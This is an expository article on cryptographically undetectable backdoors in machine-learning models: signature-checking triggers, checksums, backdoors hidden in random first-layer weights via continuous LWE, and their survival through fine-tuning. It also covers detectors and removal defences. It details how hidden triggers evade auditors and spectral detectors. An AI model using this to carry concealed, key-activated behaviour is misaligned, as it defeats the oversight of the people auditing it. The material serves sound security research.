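# Cryptographically undetectable backdoors and the limits of auditing model weights

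## What it means for a backdoor to be undetectable

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden mechanism that lets the holder of a secret change the model's output on inputs of their choice. Most of the models discussed here are neural networks, programs that turn an input such as a photograph or a form into an output through a long chain of additions and multiplications. The network's weights are the numbers that determine this calculation. A training algorithm starts with random weights and adjusts them over many examples until the outputs are mostly right. A large network has billions of weights, and a person cannot work out its behaviour by reading them the way a programmer can by reading ordinary source code.

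Training a model takes hardware, money and expertise, so many organisations pay another company to do it or download a model published by a stranger. They then have to decide whether to trust the model, with little evidence besides the model itself. An auditor is anyone who examines the model for a backdoor. For years attackers and auditors improved their methods by trial and error. In 2022 four computer scientists proved that, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, some backdoors are undetectable to any auditor with a realistic amount of computing power, even one who reads all the weights.

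### The loan classifier

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires an outside company, Snoogle, to train a loan classifier. The classifier uses a customer's name, age, income, address and requested loan amount to either approve or refuse the loan. The bank tests the finished classifier on labelled applications it withheld from Snoogle and finds that it is as accurate as Snoogle promised.

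Snoogle has also built in a way to turn any refusal into an approval by making a tiny change to the application, for example to the last digits of the loan amount. It can now sell a "profile-cleaning" service, in which it tells a customer who wanted to borrow 20,000 to ask for, say, 20,013. This change is the trigger, and the secret that Snoogle needs to compute it is the backdoor key.

The bank's accuracy test has almost no chance of exposing the backdoor, because it samples the applications the bank ordinarily receives, and these very rarely contain a trigger. If one application in a billion contains a trigger by accident, a test on 10,000 applications has about one chance in 100,000 of including one. Even if it did, a classifier that is 95% accurate makes about 500 ordinary errors on the same test, and the bank would have no reason to single out one more.

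A more careful bank would make small changes to applications itself and watch for sudden jumps in the output. Ordinary networks often fail this test too, because they have adversarial examples, which are small, unplanned changes to an input that flip the answer. Anyone can search for a natural adversarial example, while a planted trigger is meant for the holder of the key. Planted triggers can also be much smaller changes. For an input made of d numbers, Goldwasser and colleagues put natural adversarial examples at a distance of about √d from the original input and their planted ones at about d^ε, where ε can be any small positive number. With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, these distances are about 100 and 2.5.

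### Attacks and detectors without proofs

Researchers had been planting and finding backdoors long before this. The BadNets attack altered part of the training data so that a network learned to link a small visible patch in a picture with a category the attacker chose. The detector Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change that pushes inputs into each category, and flags the network if one category needs an unusually small change. Attackers also found triggers that slightly alter the whole picture, for instance by warping it, which Neural Cleanse can miss. A later detector, FeatureRE, searches the network's internal representations instead of the pixels. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues recount this history in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) and point out that even the attacks designed for stealth were guaranteed, at most, to evade particular named defences. Collins,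 Cumberland and colleagues describe the same cycle in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) and note that neither side could offer a formal guarantee.

People used the word "undetectable" loosely in this period. The security researchers Hong, Carlini and Kurakin wrote that their hand-made backdoors introduce no artifacts, and Goldwasser and colleagues replied that the claim rested on beating existing defences. A better detector might soon find the backdoors. Vaikuntanathan, one of those colleagues, told Quanta Magazine (*In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*) that the field reminded him of cryptography in the 1950s and 1960s, when people built systems that worked but had no theory of why they were secure.

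### Train, Backdoor and Activate

A proof about all possible detectors needs an exact account of what they are trying to detect. Goldwasser and colleagues give it through three efficient algorithms, here in the version for a two-way classifier whose outputs are −1 and 1:

- **Train** is the honest training algorithm. It draws labelled examples from a data distribution D and returns a classifier h.
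- **Backdoor** draws examples from the same distribution and returns a classifier h̃ together with a backdoor key bk.
- **Activate** takes an input x and the key bk and returns a new input x′, no further than a fixed distance γ from x, for which h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

These conditions are easy to meet if nobody looks inside the model. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple model that checks whether the least significant digits of the input contain a password. If they do, the model returns whatever answer the neighbouring digits encode. Otherwise it behaves normally. An auditor who opens this model finds both the check and the password.

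For a backdoor to be undetectable, the classifiers produced by Backdoor must also look like those produced by Train. The definition doesn't need a separate accuracy requirement, because if honest training gives accurate classifiers and the backdoored ones were noticeably worse, an auditor could tell them apart by measuring their accuracy.

### The guessing game

Cryptographers make "look like" precise with a game. In Choudhary and colleagues' description, a referee (the "challenger") fixes a collection of clean models, draws one at random and tosses a fair coin. On heads the auditor receives the clean model, and on tails the referee first runs the attack on it and hands over the result. The auditor examines the model and guesses how the coin landed. The auditor may know the full attack algorithm, and lacks only the random choices made during the attack, the trigger and the target category.

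Guessing blindly already gives the right answer half the time, so the score measures the improvement on that:

advantage = |2 × (probability of a correct guess) − 1|

An auditor who is right 50% of the time has an advantage of 0, one who is right 56% of the time has 2 × 0.56 − 1 = 0.12, and one who is never wrong has 1. The definition uses an absolute value because an auditor who is right 44% of the time could reverse every verdict and be right 56% of the time. The advantage also equals the difference between the rates at which the auditor flags backdoored and clean models. An auditor who flags 62% of backdoored models and 50% of clean ones is right 56% of the time, and 0.62 − 0.50 = 0.12.

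Choudhary and colleagues ran three published detectors, including Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE, against their own backdoor and measured a mean advantage of 0.12. That result applies only to those three detectors, whereas a definition of undetectability has to bound the advantage of every auditor in some large class, including auditors nobody has thought of yet.

In this game, only a random procedure for producing models can be undetectable, because for any single backdoored network, some auditor wins by recognising that exact file of weights. The attacker's secret is in the procedure's random choices.

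### Efficient auditors and negligible advantages

In most of the theorems, the auditors are efficient algorithms, meaning that their running time is at most some fixed power of the problem's size n. They may also make random choices. On a machine that does a billion steps per second, an algorithm that takes n³ steps finishes in about a millisecond at n = 100, while one that tries all 2^n possible keys would need some 40 trillion years. The limit on computation rules out searching for the key directly, which an auditor with unlimited time could often do.

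Two families of random objects are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient algorithm has only a negligible advantage in telling them apart. An advantage is negligible if, as n grows, it eventually drops below 1/n, 1/n², and one divided by any other polynomial in n. For example, 2^(−n) is negligible, but 1/√n and 1/n^10 are not, even though they also shrink towards zero.

The difference between a small advantage and a negligible one matters once the auditor has more than one model to examine. Suppose a supplier ships 100 models, each made with fresh randomness, and either all are clean or all are backdoored. A detector that raises an alarm on 50% of clean models and 62% of backdoored ones should raise about 50 alarms if the models are clean and 62 if they are backdoored, and chance typically moves the count by only about 5 either way. So a detector that is unreliable on one model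 becomes fairly reliable on a hundred. The number of models needed grows as one over the square of the advantage. With an advantage of 1/√n, the auditor needs around n models, which is feasible for an efficient algorithm, but with a negligible advantage, no polynomial number of models is enough.

Goldwasser and colleagues require the auditor's advantage to be negligible. Choudhary and colleagues require only that it shrink to zero as the network's layers become wider, because they rely on a hardness assumption that has this weaker form. Both requirements describe what happens as n grows, and neither bounds the auditor's advantage for a network of a given size.

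Nobody can check every efficient algorithm one by one, so the proofs work by reduction. They show how to turn any successful auditor into an algorithm that solves a problem cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. This belief is called the hardness assumption, and the theorem's guarantee that no efficient auditor will succeed depends on it being true.

### What the auditor may see, and how long the auditor may compute

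Undetectability depends on how much of the model the auditor can see, as well as on the auditor's computing time. Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor black-box undetectable if no efficient auditor can win the game by choosing inputs and observing the outputs. It is white-box undetectable if no efficient auditor can win even with a complete description of the model, including the architecture and every weight. They also define a much weaker notion for an auditor who learns only statistics such as the average error. "Black-box" and "white-box" describe the auditor's access here, though in other security research they often describe the attacker's.

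White-box undetectability is the stronger guarantee, since an auditor who has the weights can still run the model on any input, as a black-box auditor does. It is also harder for an attacker to achieve. Goldwasser and colleagues achieve black-box undetectability for any classifier by adding a component that checks the input for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Their white-box result covers only particular networks with one hidden layer, where the attacker hides the backdoor in the random numbers that training starts from.

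Statistical undetectability removes the limit on the observer's computation. It is measured by the total variation distance between two probability distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they give to each outcome. For example, suppose one die is fair and another is loaded to show six with probability 1/4 and each other number with probability 3/20. The probabilities differ by 1/12 for the six and by 1/60 for each of the other five numbers. These differences add up to 1/6, so the distance is 1/12. If an observer sees one roll and has to say which die it came from, the best strategy is to answer "loaded" on a six and "fair" otherwise. The advantage of this strategy is 1/4 − 1/6, which is also 1/12. As Wichs and Kiffer (2017) note in *Lecture 4*, the distance always equals the advantage of the best possible test, with no limit on how much that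 test computes.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, call a backdoor statistically undetectable if the total variation distance between clean and backdoored models, weights included, goes to zero as the models grow. Of the three notions, only this one helps the attacker against an auditor with unlimited computing power. It is not stronger in every respect, though, because "goes to zero" is a weaker requirement than "negligible". In their construction, the first layer compresses n input numbers into m, and an efficient test can tell backdoored models from clean ones with an advantage of order √(m/n). With a million inputs and m = 100, that is around 0.01, up to constant factors. An auditor could conclude little from one such model, but by this estimate some tens of thousands of independently made ones would be enough to show whether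 they were backdoored.

### Properties that sound similar

An undetectable backdoor may still be easy for others to exploit once somebody has used it. Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor non-replicable if an outsider without the key who can request triggered versions of many inputs has no noticeably better chance of producing a new one than one who has only the model. Their backdoor based on digital signatures meets this definition. Their white-box backdoor for random Fourier features, a method that trains only the last layer on top of fixed random ones, does not, because its Activate algorithm adds the same key to every input. Anyone who sees an input and its triggered version can subtract one from the other to recover the key.

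A backdoor can also be easy to detect but impossible for an auditor to trigger. It is unelicitable if no efficient auditor can make the hidden behaviour appear, even when the auditor suspects it is there. The simplest form of the signature backdoor comes close to this. An auditor who reads the network may well notice the component that checks signatures, but without the key cannot find an input on which the backdoored model and the original give different answers. The auditor therefore cannot find out what the model would do if the backdoor were triggered.

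An undetectable backdoor can sometimes still be removed. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there were none. They prove that backdoors can be removed in a similar way for some learning tasks, under assumptions about the true labels.

### Indistinguishable from what?

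In each version of the game, the referee draws the clean model from a probability distribution of honest models, called the clean reference, against which the auditor has to compare. A theorem that a backdoor is undetectable always assumes a particular clean reference, and the same claim can be false for a different one. The main results use quite different clean references.

| Result | What the auditor sees | Clean reference |
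|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signature backdoor | Answers to queries | The output of any chosen training algorithm |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random-feature backdoor | All weights and the training data | The same kind of network, trained on the same data with honest random numbers |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | All weights | A network trained by any method and then obfuscated |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | All weights | A network whose first layer consists of honest, fixed random numbers |
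| Choudhary and colleagues | All weights | A trained image classifier with random noise added to some of its weights |

Whether a backdoor is undetectable can depend heavily on which honest networks the backdoored one is compared with. Kalavasis and colleagues compare it with honest networks that have been obfuscated, meaning rewritten so that they behave as before but are very hard to understand. A company might obfuscate its networks for honest reasons, such as protecting trade secrets or private training data. If every honest supplier does so, an unreadable network is no cause for suspicion, and a backdoor can be hidden in it. Bogdanov and colleagues object that such honest models are contrived, since they must contain obfuscated circuits, and that the method is far from practical. The theorem still holds, but it applies less widely, because a bank that expects an ordinary network can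 recognize and reject an obfuscated one.

Choudhary and colleagues wanted to backdoor classifiers that someone has already trained, but no one can write down the probability distribution of the weights that ordinary training produces. They therefore constructed a reference for comparison by adding a small amount of random noise to some of a benign classifier's weights. If the classifier separates its categories clearly enough, the noise changes none of its answers. The backdoored version has the same noise plus a faint hidden pattern, and finding that pattern is as hard as sparse PCA, a statistical problem that researchers believe is intractable in the relevant range. Choudhary and colleagues justify this reference by arguing that whether a model has a backdoor depends only on its answers. If so, a sound detector must pass the noisy model, because it gives the same answers as the benign one,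 and so cannot reliably catch the backdoored version.

That argument works against an auditor who asks only whether the model contains a backdoor. Many auditors can ask a cruder question, whether the model came from an ordinary training run, and the theorem does not show that noisy weights are indistinguishable from ordinary ones. An auditor who has the benign classifier can also subtract one set of weights from the other to see which weights changed. If the hardness assumption holds, however, the difference gives no efficient way to tell whether the change is noise alone or noise with a backdoor.

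## Signature backdoors hidden from auditors who can only query

In the signature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues, the attacker leaves the original classifier unchanged and adds a second component that examines the same input. This component does nothing on almost every input, but on a triggered input it replaces the classifier's answer with the attacker's. The backdoor's security depends on the condition the component checks. Goldwasser and colleagues start with a condition that needs no cryptography.

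### A checksum as the trigger

Suppose the input is a list of d numbers. The attacker divides their positions into n groups and picks a random string v of n bits, one for each group. A group passes if its number of non-negative entries is odd and its bit is 1, or if that number is even and its bit is 0. The checksum holds only if all n groups pass. When it does, the network outputs the sign of one entry, which the attacker chose in advance, instead of the classifier's output.

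For any fixed input, each group passes with probability 1/2 over the random choice of v, so the checksum holds by accident with probability 2^(−n). Goldwasser and colleagues suggest an n of around 2,048, which makes an accident practically impossible. Someone who knows v can trigger the backdoor on any input by giving the output entry the sign they want, then flipping the sign of one entry in each group that fails. This changes at most n + 1 entries, which for n = 2,048 is about 0.2% of an input with a million entries.

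An auditor who can only query the network has almost no chance of finding the trigger. Each query tests one of the 2^n possible strings, so q queries succeed with probability at most q/2^n, and until one succeeds the answers are exactly those of the original classifier. This holds however much the auditor computes between queries, so the checksum is secure against such an auditor without any hardness assumption. But anyone who reads the network can copy v out of it, and anyone who knows the grouping can work out v from a single triggered input. The backdoor is therefore replicable, which Goldwasser and colleagues fix with digital signatures.

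### Replacing the checksum with a signature

A digital signature scheme has three algorithms. The first generates a secret signing key and a public verification key. The second uses the signing key to sign a message, and the third uses the verification key to accept or reject a message and its signature. The scheme is strongly unforgeable if an efficient attacker who has the verification key and can request signatures on messages of their choice has only a negligible chance of producing a valid message-signature pair that they have not already received. A new valid signature on a previously signed message also counts as a forgery.

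A network can therefore contain everything it needs to check signatures without containing what anyone would need to make one. Goldwasser and colleagues split the input into three parts: w, which is most of it, a single bit y, and a block σ with room for an n-bit signature. If h is the original classifier and vk the verification key, the backdoored classifier is

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y) under vk, and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

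If an output of 1 means approval, Snoogle sets y to 0, signs w and y together, and writes the signature into σ. This changes at most n + 1 bits of the application. Because the signature covers w, a customer cannot reuse it in an application with different details.

### Why finding the backdoor means forging a signature

The proof that this backdoor is black-box undetectable shows how to turn a successful auditor into a signature forger. The forger starts with only the verification key. It trains a classifier h, builds h̃ around the key, and answers the auditor's queries with h̃, which runs without the signing key. It also checks each query for a valid signature. If no query contains one, h̃ and h give the same answers, so the auditor cannot tell them apart. Any advantage must therefore come from runs in which some query contains a valid signature, and that signature is a forgery. The auditor's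 advantage is thus no larger than the chance of forging a signature, which is negligible. Because the forger has a complete description of h̃, even an auditor who reads the weights cannot trigger the backdoor.

The signature backdoor assumes only that one-way functions exist, which is about as mild as cryptographic assumptions get. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert. Multiplying two large primes is a standard candidate, since nobody knows an efficient way to recover the primes from their product. Naor, Yung and Rompel showed around 1990 that strongly unforgeable signatures exist if one-way functions do. The white-box constructions for random weights need stronger assumptions about the hardness of particular problems.

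Proving that the backdoor is non-replicable takes another step, because an outsider may find natural adversarial examples without any help. Suppose an outsider who has requested many triggered inputs produces a new input that flips the output. If it contains a valid signature, the outsider has forged one. If it does not, the outsider could have found it without the requests. They could have generated their own pair of keys, put the verification key into a copy of the model, made triggered inputs for that copy, and then used whatever they found on the original. Buying a hundred cleaned profiles from Snoogle therefore doesn't help a customer make another. If the original classifier had no natural adversarial examples, every input to the backdoored one would have an adversarial example nearby, and no efficient outsider could find any of them.

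### Inputs that are not bits

The proof assumes that inputs are strings of bits. Goldwasser and colleagues extend it to real numbers by letting the sign of each number stand for a bit. That is safe if the network reads the sign with a hard threshold, but most modern networks are built from continuous units such as the ReLU, which outputs x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. An auditor can give such a network numbers like 0.3 or −7 in place of bits.

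Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Neural Cryptography*, studied what cryptography loses in this setting. Shamir, a coauthor, gave a small example in a talk of the same title. The unit ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1) checks a three-bit password, because it outputs 1 when the input is 101 and 0 for the other seven combinations of bits. For an n-bit password, an auditor who tries only bits needs on the order of 2^n queries, while one who can use real numbers needs n. The second auditor sets every entry to 0.5, raises one entry at a time by n, and concludes that the corresponding bit is 1 if the output is positive and 0 otherwise.

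For the same reason, a signature scheme that is secure on bits may be easy to forge when its verifier is rewritten as a ReLU network. Gerault and colleagues fix this by adding a few layers that push each input towards 0 or 1 and force the output to 0 if any input lies in an ambiguous middle range. Any real-valued signature that passes then yields a valid signature in bits, so forging is as hard as before.

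This guarantee holds for exact real numbers, but computers round. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography*, attacked a protected neural network version of the AES cipher. They recovered its first round key with 128 queries, using an input value that the extra layers failed to round to a bit. They blocked the attack with one more step, but it is still unknown whether the whole construction can have a guarantee in finite precision. The attack does not forge signatures, because it extracts a secret key and a signature verifier contains none. But it shows that a proof about exact numbers may not hold for the network a computer runs.

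### What a reader of the weights can find

Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu (2026) point out in their lecture notes, *Backdoors in ML Models*, that the proof does not cover an auditor who inspects the verifier itself. A loan classifier does not need a verifier, so a bank that recognised one in the weights could reject the model.

Goldwasser and colleagues looked for a verifier that would stand out less. They chose a signature scheme based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. To verify a signature, the network checks several linear equations in which only the remainder after division by a fixed number matters. A sine wave repeats at regular intervals, so units that compute sines can handle remainders easily, and the whole verifier fits into four layers. This verifier looks more like a trained network than an ordinary logic circuit does, but they could not prove that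 an auditor would miss it. Kalavasis and colleagues later hid the verifier by obfuscating the whole network.

A bank can also disable the backdoor without looking for it. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues suggest writing zeros or random bits over the part of each input that would hold the signature before running the model on it. The bank loses any real information in that part. It also has to know which part to overwrite, which it cannot learn by querying the model. Adding noise to the whole input removes the need to know this but has other limits.

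### Whether the backdoor survives further training

A client who cannot find a backdoor might try to remove it by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on their own data. Fine-tuning normally uses gradient descent. For each weight, the algorithm calculates the rate at which the loss, a measure of the model's error, changes as that weight changes, and then moves the weight in the direction that reduces the loss. These rates together form the gradient, and a weight whose rate is zero does not change.

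Goldwasser and colleagues point out that most natural versions of the signature backdoor survive fine-tuning. The client's data contain no valid signatures, so the verifier rejects every example. If the verifier's last unit is a ReLU or a threshold, the gradients for its weights are then zero, so fine-tuning can alter the classifier without changing the verifier.

They also prove a more general theorem that anyone can convert any network into one that computes the same function and has a gradient of zero for every loss. The new network has one more layer and is a constant factor larger. It contains three copies of the original side by side, each of which outputs 0 or 1, and a final unit that outputs 1 if the three outputs add up to at least 3/2. Changing one weight inside a copy, by any amount, can change only that copy's output, and the other two still determine the result. When the copies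 are unchanged, their outputs add up to 0 or 3, so moving the final unit's threshold anywhere between those values makes no difference. Since no single weight affects the output, the gradient is zero and gradient descent leaves the network unchanged.

The theorem's claim about "every loss" does not extend to losses that also depend directly on the weights, because the proof traces the loss through the network's outputs. Weight decay, for example, is a common part of training that shrinks the weights by a small fraction at each step. If it shrinks the three coefficients in the final vote by 0.1% per step and leaves the threshold at 3/2, each coefficient is below 1/2 after 693 steps. Even three votes of 1 then fall short of the threshold, so the network outputs 0 for every input.

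The theorem also depends largely on the threshold units. A tiny change to a weight rarely flips a threshold unit, so a network made of them has a zero gradient almost everywhere even without the copies. The copies handle the exceptions, such as a unit that computes "and" by checking whether x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2, which sits exactly on its threshold when both inputs are 1. But they protect only against changes to one weight at a time. If a client adds random noise to all the weights, about half of the units sitting on their thresholds will fail in all three copies. An attacker could prevent that by lowering the threshold to 1.5. A client who replaces the final layer is harder to guard against, because doing so removes the vote. A client who fine-tuned such a network would also notice that the network learned nothing.

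Pruning and quantization are also common ways of altering a model, but they do not follow a gradient, so the persistence theorem does not apply to them. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) tests both among several defences for language models. Its pruning sets to zero the half of the values closest to zero in a small add-on set of weights, and its quantization stores each weight with only 4 bits. The vote would do little against pruning, because the three copies are identical and a rule that removes the smallest weights removes the same ones from each.

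In practice, a backdoor can survive fine-tuning even when the gradient isn't zero. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports experiments on backdoors planted through training, without cryptography. In one, the researchers took a small language model with a backdoor in a sentiment-classification task and fine-tuned it on programming and arithmetic. After an ordinary update of all the weights, the trigger worked 67% of the time, and accuracy on the sentiment task was 81%. Two measures that preserved the model's original skill also preserved the backdoor. The trigger worked every time when the researchers mixed some of the old sentiment data back in, which gave an accuracy of about 88%, and when they froze some of the weights.

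*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) gives a way to see why training on clean data can help a backdoor. Let G_cl be the gradient of the loss on clean data and G_bd the gradient of the loss on triggered data, which is low when the backdoor works well. A small step of size η on clean data changes the backdoor loss by about

−η × ⟨G_bd, G_cl⟩,

where the brackets stand for the inner product, a number that is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. In that case the client's own training strengthens the backdoor. In the three-copy network both gradients are zero, so training neither strengthens nor weakens it.

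### A signature backdoor for image classifiers

In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025), Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra built a version of the signature backdoor for image classifiers. They hid a message and its signature in the lowest bits of an image's pixel values, where the change is invisible to the eye. A decoder extracts both and passes them to a verifier that runs alongside the classifier. If the signature is valid, the program swaps the classifier's scores so that a wrong category gets the highest score.

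On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the backdoored model's accuracy was 92.29% without valid signatures and 0.80% with them. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand categories, accuracy fell from 80.11% to 1.03%. When Ngo and colleagues embedded the signature at the wrong pixels, accuracy did not drop. These results show that the hidden bits reach the verifier intact. They do not test the security, which rests on the signature scheme. The drop in accuracy follows from the design, since the program overrides the classifier whenever a signature passes.

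The experiments also show how much room a signature needs. The common scheme Ed25519 produces signatures of 512 bits, or about 154 decimal digits. That is too many to hide in a loan form, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. Signatures from Dilithium2, a scheme designed to resist quantum computers, are about 19,000 bits long and fit only into the ImageNet pictures. Decoding them took up to 25.8 times as long as running the classifier. Because the program has to decode every image before it can check for a signature, an auditor who timed the answers might notice the delay. The definition of black-box undetectability covers only the answers themselves, not their timing. A single wrong pixel is enough to stop the trigger from working, and Ngo and colleagues assume that the attacker's image reaches the program unprocessed.

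The verifier in this design is code separate from the network, so the weights contain no backdoor. A customer who downloaded only the weights would get a classifier without the backdoor, and one who received the whole program could find the verifier by reading the source code. So the result is most relevant when a company runs a model on its own servers and lets customers send queries.

Ngo and colleagues also put the same mechanism to defensive uses:

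- **Watermarking.** The owner wants to prove that a model is theirs. With valid signatures, the model gives the owner's prearranged labels on 100 test images every time. Without them, it matches 14% of the labels in the CIFAR-10 version and none in the ImageNet version.
- **Authentication.** The model gives useful answers only to users with a valid key. Without one, accuracy drops to 9.91% on CIFAR-10 and 0.09% on ImageNet, about what random guessing would achieve.
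- **Tracking leaks.** Each of 100 users gets a copy that matches a different set of labels. A copy scores 100% on its own set and at most 23% on any other user's, so the owner can tell whose copy leaked.

Ngo and colleagues prove that the watermark survives any change to the classifier, because the verifier is separate from it. The same separation also makes the watermark easy to remove. The thief they imagine, who gets the model through malware or with an insider's help, could take the classifier and leave the verifier behind. Their guarantees require that outsiders can only query the model. Even then, they acknowledge, the watermark does not stop someone from training a new model to imitate the old one's answers. The authentication scheme also has a weakness, because users must send their secret signing key with each request, which ordinary signature schemes never require.

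## Backdoors hidden in the random weights of one-layer networks

An auditor who reads the weights can find the signature verifier because the attacker had to add it to the network. In the two white-box constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues, the attacker runs the training algorithm the client asked for, on the client's own data, and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses. These numbers become the weights of the network's first layer. The attacker draws them from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Anyone who knows the pattern can control the network's output, but no efficient auditor can distinguish these weights from ordinary random ones.

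A client might ask for a cryptographic proof that the supplier ran the right program on the right data. The supplier could provide this proof even for a backdoored model, unless the proof also had to cover the source of the random numbers.

### A random layer of cosines

The first construction uses random Fourier features, a method that Rahimi and Recht published in 2007. The network has one hidden layer of m units. Unit i has a list g_i of d random weights, one for each number in the input, and a random offset b_i between 0 and 1. From an input x it computes the feature

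φ_i(x) = cos(2π(⟨g_i, x⟩ + b_i)).

The weights are independent draws from the standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and they never change. Training only chooses the last layer's weights w_1, …, w_m, and the classifier's answer is the sign of the score

s(x) = w_1 φ_1(x) + … + w_m φ_m(x).

Inputs close together produce similar features, while distant inputs produce unrelated ones. With enough features, this simple classifier approximates a method that compares each new input with the training examples by distance, which needs much more computation. The classifier is popular because its last layer is quick to fit. It suits an attacker because the first layer should look random whatever the training data.

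### How the key flips every cosine

A cosine repeats after every full turn and changes sign after half a turn. The attacker therefore wants a key bk whose inner product with every g_i is close to a half-integer, such as 7.5 or −2.5. Adding this key to an input then shifts the angle inside every cosine by roughly a whole number of turns plus a half.

Suppose that for some input the quantity ⟨g_i, x⟩ + b_i is 0.30, so the feature is cos(2π × 0.30) = −0.309. If ⟨g_i, bk⟩ = 7.5, adding the key to the input raises the quantity to 7.80. The seven full turns don't affect the cosine, so the feature becomes cos(2π × 0.80) = +0.309. The same happens to the other features, so the score changes sign and the classifier's answer flips, even though the program contains no step that checks for a trigger.

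The inner products are only approximately half-integers. If this one were 7.501, the feature would become 0.315 instead of 0.309. The flip still works as long as these errors add up to less than the size of the original score. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that no input has a score extremely close to zero, and the attacker keeps the total error below that minimum size. Inputs near the boundary between the two answers might not flip, but ordinary methods for finding adversarial examples can move them across it.

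The key changes d^(1/c) coordinates of the input and has length 2d^(1/(2c)), for any whole number c the attacker chooses. With d = 10,000 and c = 2, it changes 100 coordinates by about 2 each and has length 20. With honest weights, the inner products with such a key would have a standard deviation of 20 and their fractional parts would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so adding the key would scramble the cosines instead of negating them. The attacker therefore picks the key first and draws the weights to fit it.

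### Learning with errors and Gaussian pancakes

Such weights must be hard to tell from honest ones, and the reason they are comes from cryptography. Learning with errors (LWE), which Regev introduced in 2005, is the problem of solving linear equations that contain small errors. A secret list of whole numbers s stays fixed. Each sample consists of a random list a and the number

b = ⟨a, s⟩ + e (mod q),

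where e is a small random error and "mod q" means keeping the remainder after division by q. For example, if s = (3, 5) and q = 17, the list a = (4, 9) gives 57, which leaves a remainder of 6, and an error of 1 makes it 7. Without errors, anyone could find s by eliminating one unknown at a time. With them, each elimination step combines several errors, and they soon swamp the answer. In the decision version, the task is only to tell such samples from ones in which b is random. Much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers relies on this problem being hard.

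Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous LWE*, replaced the whole numbers with real ones. In their problem, CLWE, the secret is a direction u, written as a vector of length 1. Each sample consists of a random Gaussian vector y and the number

z = γ⟨y, u⟩ + e (mod 1),

where e is Gaussian noise of size β. As y moves along the secret direction, z runs from 0 to 1 and starts again γ times per unit of distance. The decision problem is to tell these samples from ones in which z is uniformly random.

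The vectors y for which z is close to a chosen value lie in thin parallel layers, about 1/γ apart and β/γ thick. In all other directions, the vectors have an ordinary Gaussian distribution. Researchers call these layers Gaussian pancakes. Goldwasser and colleagues choose the value 1/2, so that γ⟨y, u⟩ is always close to a half-integer. They use the vectors y as the first-layer weights and γu as the key. In the example with a key of length 20, the layers are 0.05 apart, and about 80 of them lie within two standard deviations of the centre.

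This key would change every coordinate. To make it sparse, the attacker builds the pancakes in 100 dimensions, scatters those coordinates at random among the 10,000, and fills the rest with ordinary Gaussian numbers. The hidden problem has only 100 dimensions, which affects how secure the backdoor is at any particular size.

### From an auditor to a lattice solver

If an efficient auditor could tell these networks from honestly trained ones, anyone could use it to tell pancakes from ordinary Gaussian vectors. They would take m vectors of unknown origin, use them as the first layer, draw the offsets, train the last layer and give the network to the auditor. The network is honestly trained if the vectors are ordinary Gaussians and backdoored if they are pancakes, so the auditor would have the same advantage in distinguishing the vectors as in distinguishing the networks. This argument works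 for any data and any way of training the last layer, including methods designed to resist adversarial examples.

Bruna and colleagues show that an efficient CLWE solver would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for two standard lattice problems: estimating the length of the shortest non-zero vector and finding a full set of short independent vectors. The algorithm would work for every lattice, even if the auditor succeeded only on randomly generated networks.

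The central step turns a lattice problem into CLWE samples. Take a point t that lies a short, unknown step v away from a point p, and suppose p has a whole-number inner product with every point of some lattice. For a lattice point y,

⟨y, t⟩ = ⟨y, p⟩ + ⟨y, v⟩,

and the first term on the right is a whole number. The fractional part of ⟨y, t⟩, which anyone can calculate, therefore equals that of ⟨y, v⟩. With a little added noise, many such pairs become CLWE samples whose secret direction is that of v, so a CLWE solver can find the step. A quantum procedure uses this ability to produce shorter and shorter lattice vectors.

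Because this algorithm is quantum, the original theorem has to assume that lattice problems are hard even for quantum computers. Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2022), in *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE*, removed that requirement by converting LWE samples directly into CLWE samples. Earlier work had already linked LWE to lattice problems without quantum steps. The conversion also works for sparse secrets, the kind the backdoor uses.

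Hiding the backdoor requires the noise. Bruna and colleagues showed how to find the secret direction efficiently when β = 0, much as Gaussian elimination solves LWE without errors. The attacker therefore has to accept inner products that are slightly off from half-integers, so the cosines flip only approximately.

### Why spectral tests fail

Many backdoor detectors are spectral. They measure how much a collection of vectors varies in each direction and look for a direction that stands out. Pancakes defeat this test because their layers are evenly spaced, close together and weighted by a bell curve, so the weights have almost exactly the mean and variance of an ordinary Gaussian along the key. An auditor who knew the key could see the layers by plotting the weights along it, but the variances do not reveal that direction.

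Bruna and colleagues estimate that a test based on variances takes about exp(γ²) steps, or roughly 10^173 for γ = 20. They also prove that the problem is hard for every algorithm that relies only on estimated averages, a broad family of statistical methods. An auditor with unlimited time could find the backdoor by trying directions until the layers appeared, so it is hidden only from efficient auditors. Collins and colleagues have since built this backdoor with ordinary numerical software.

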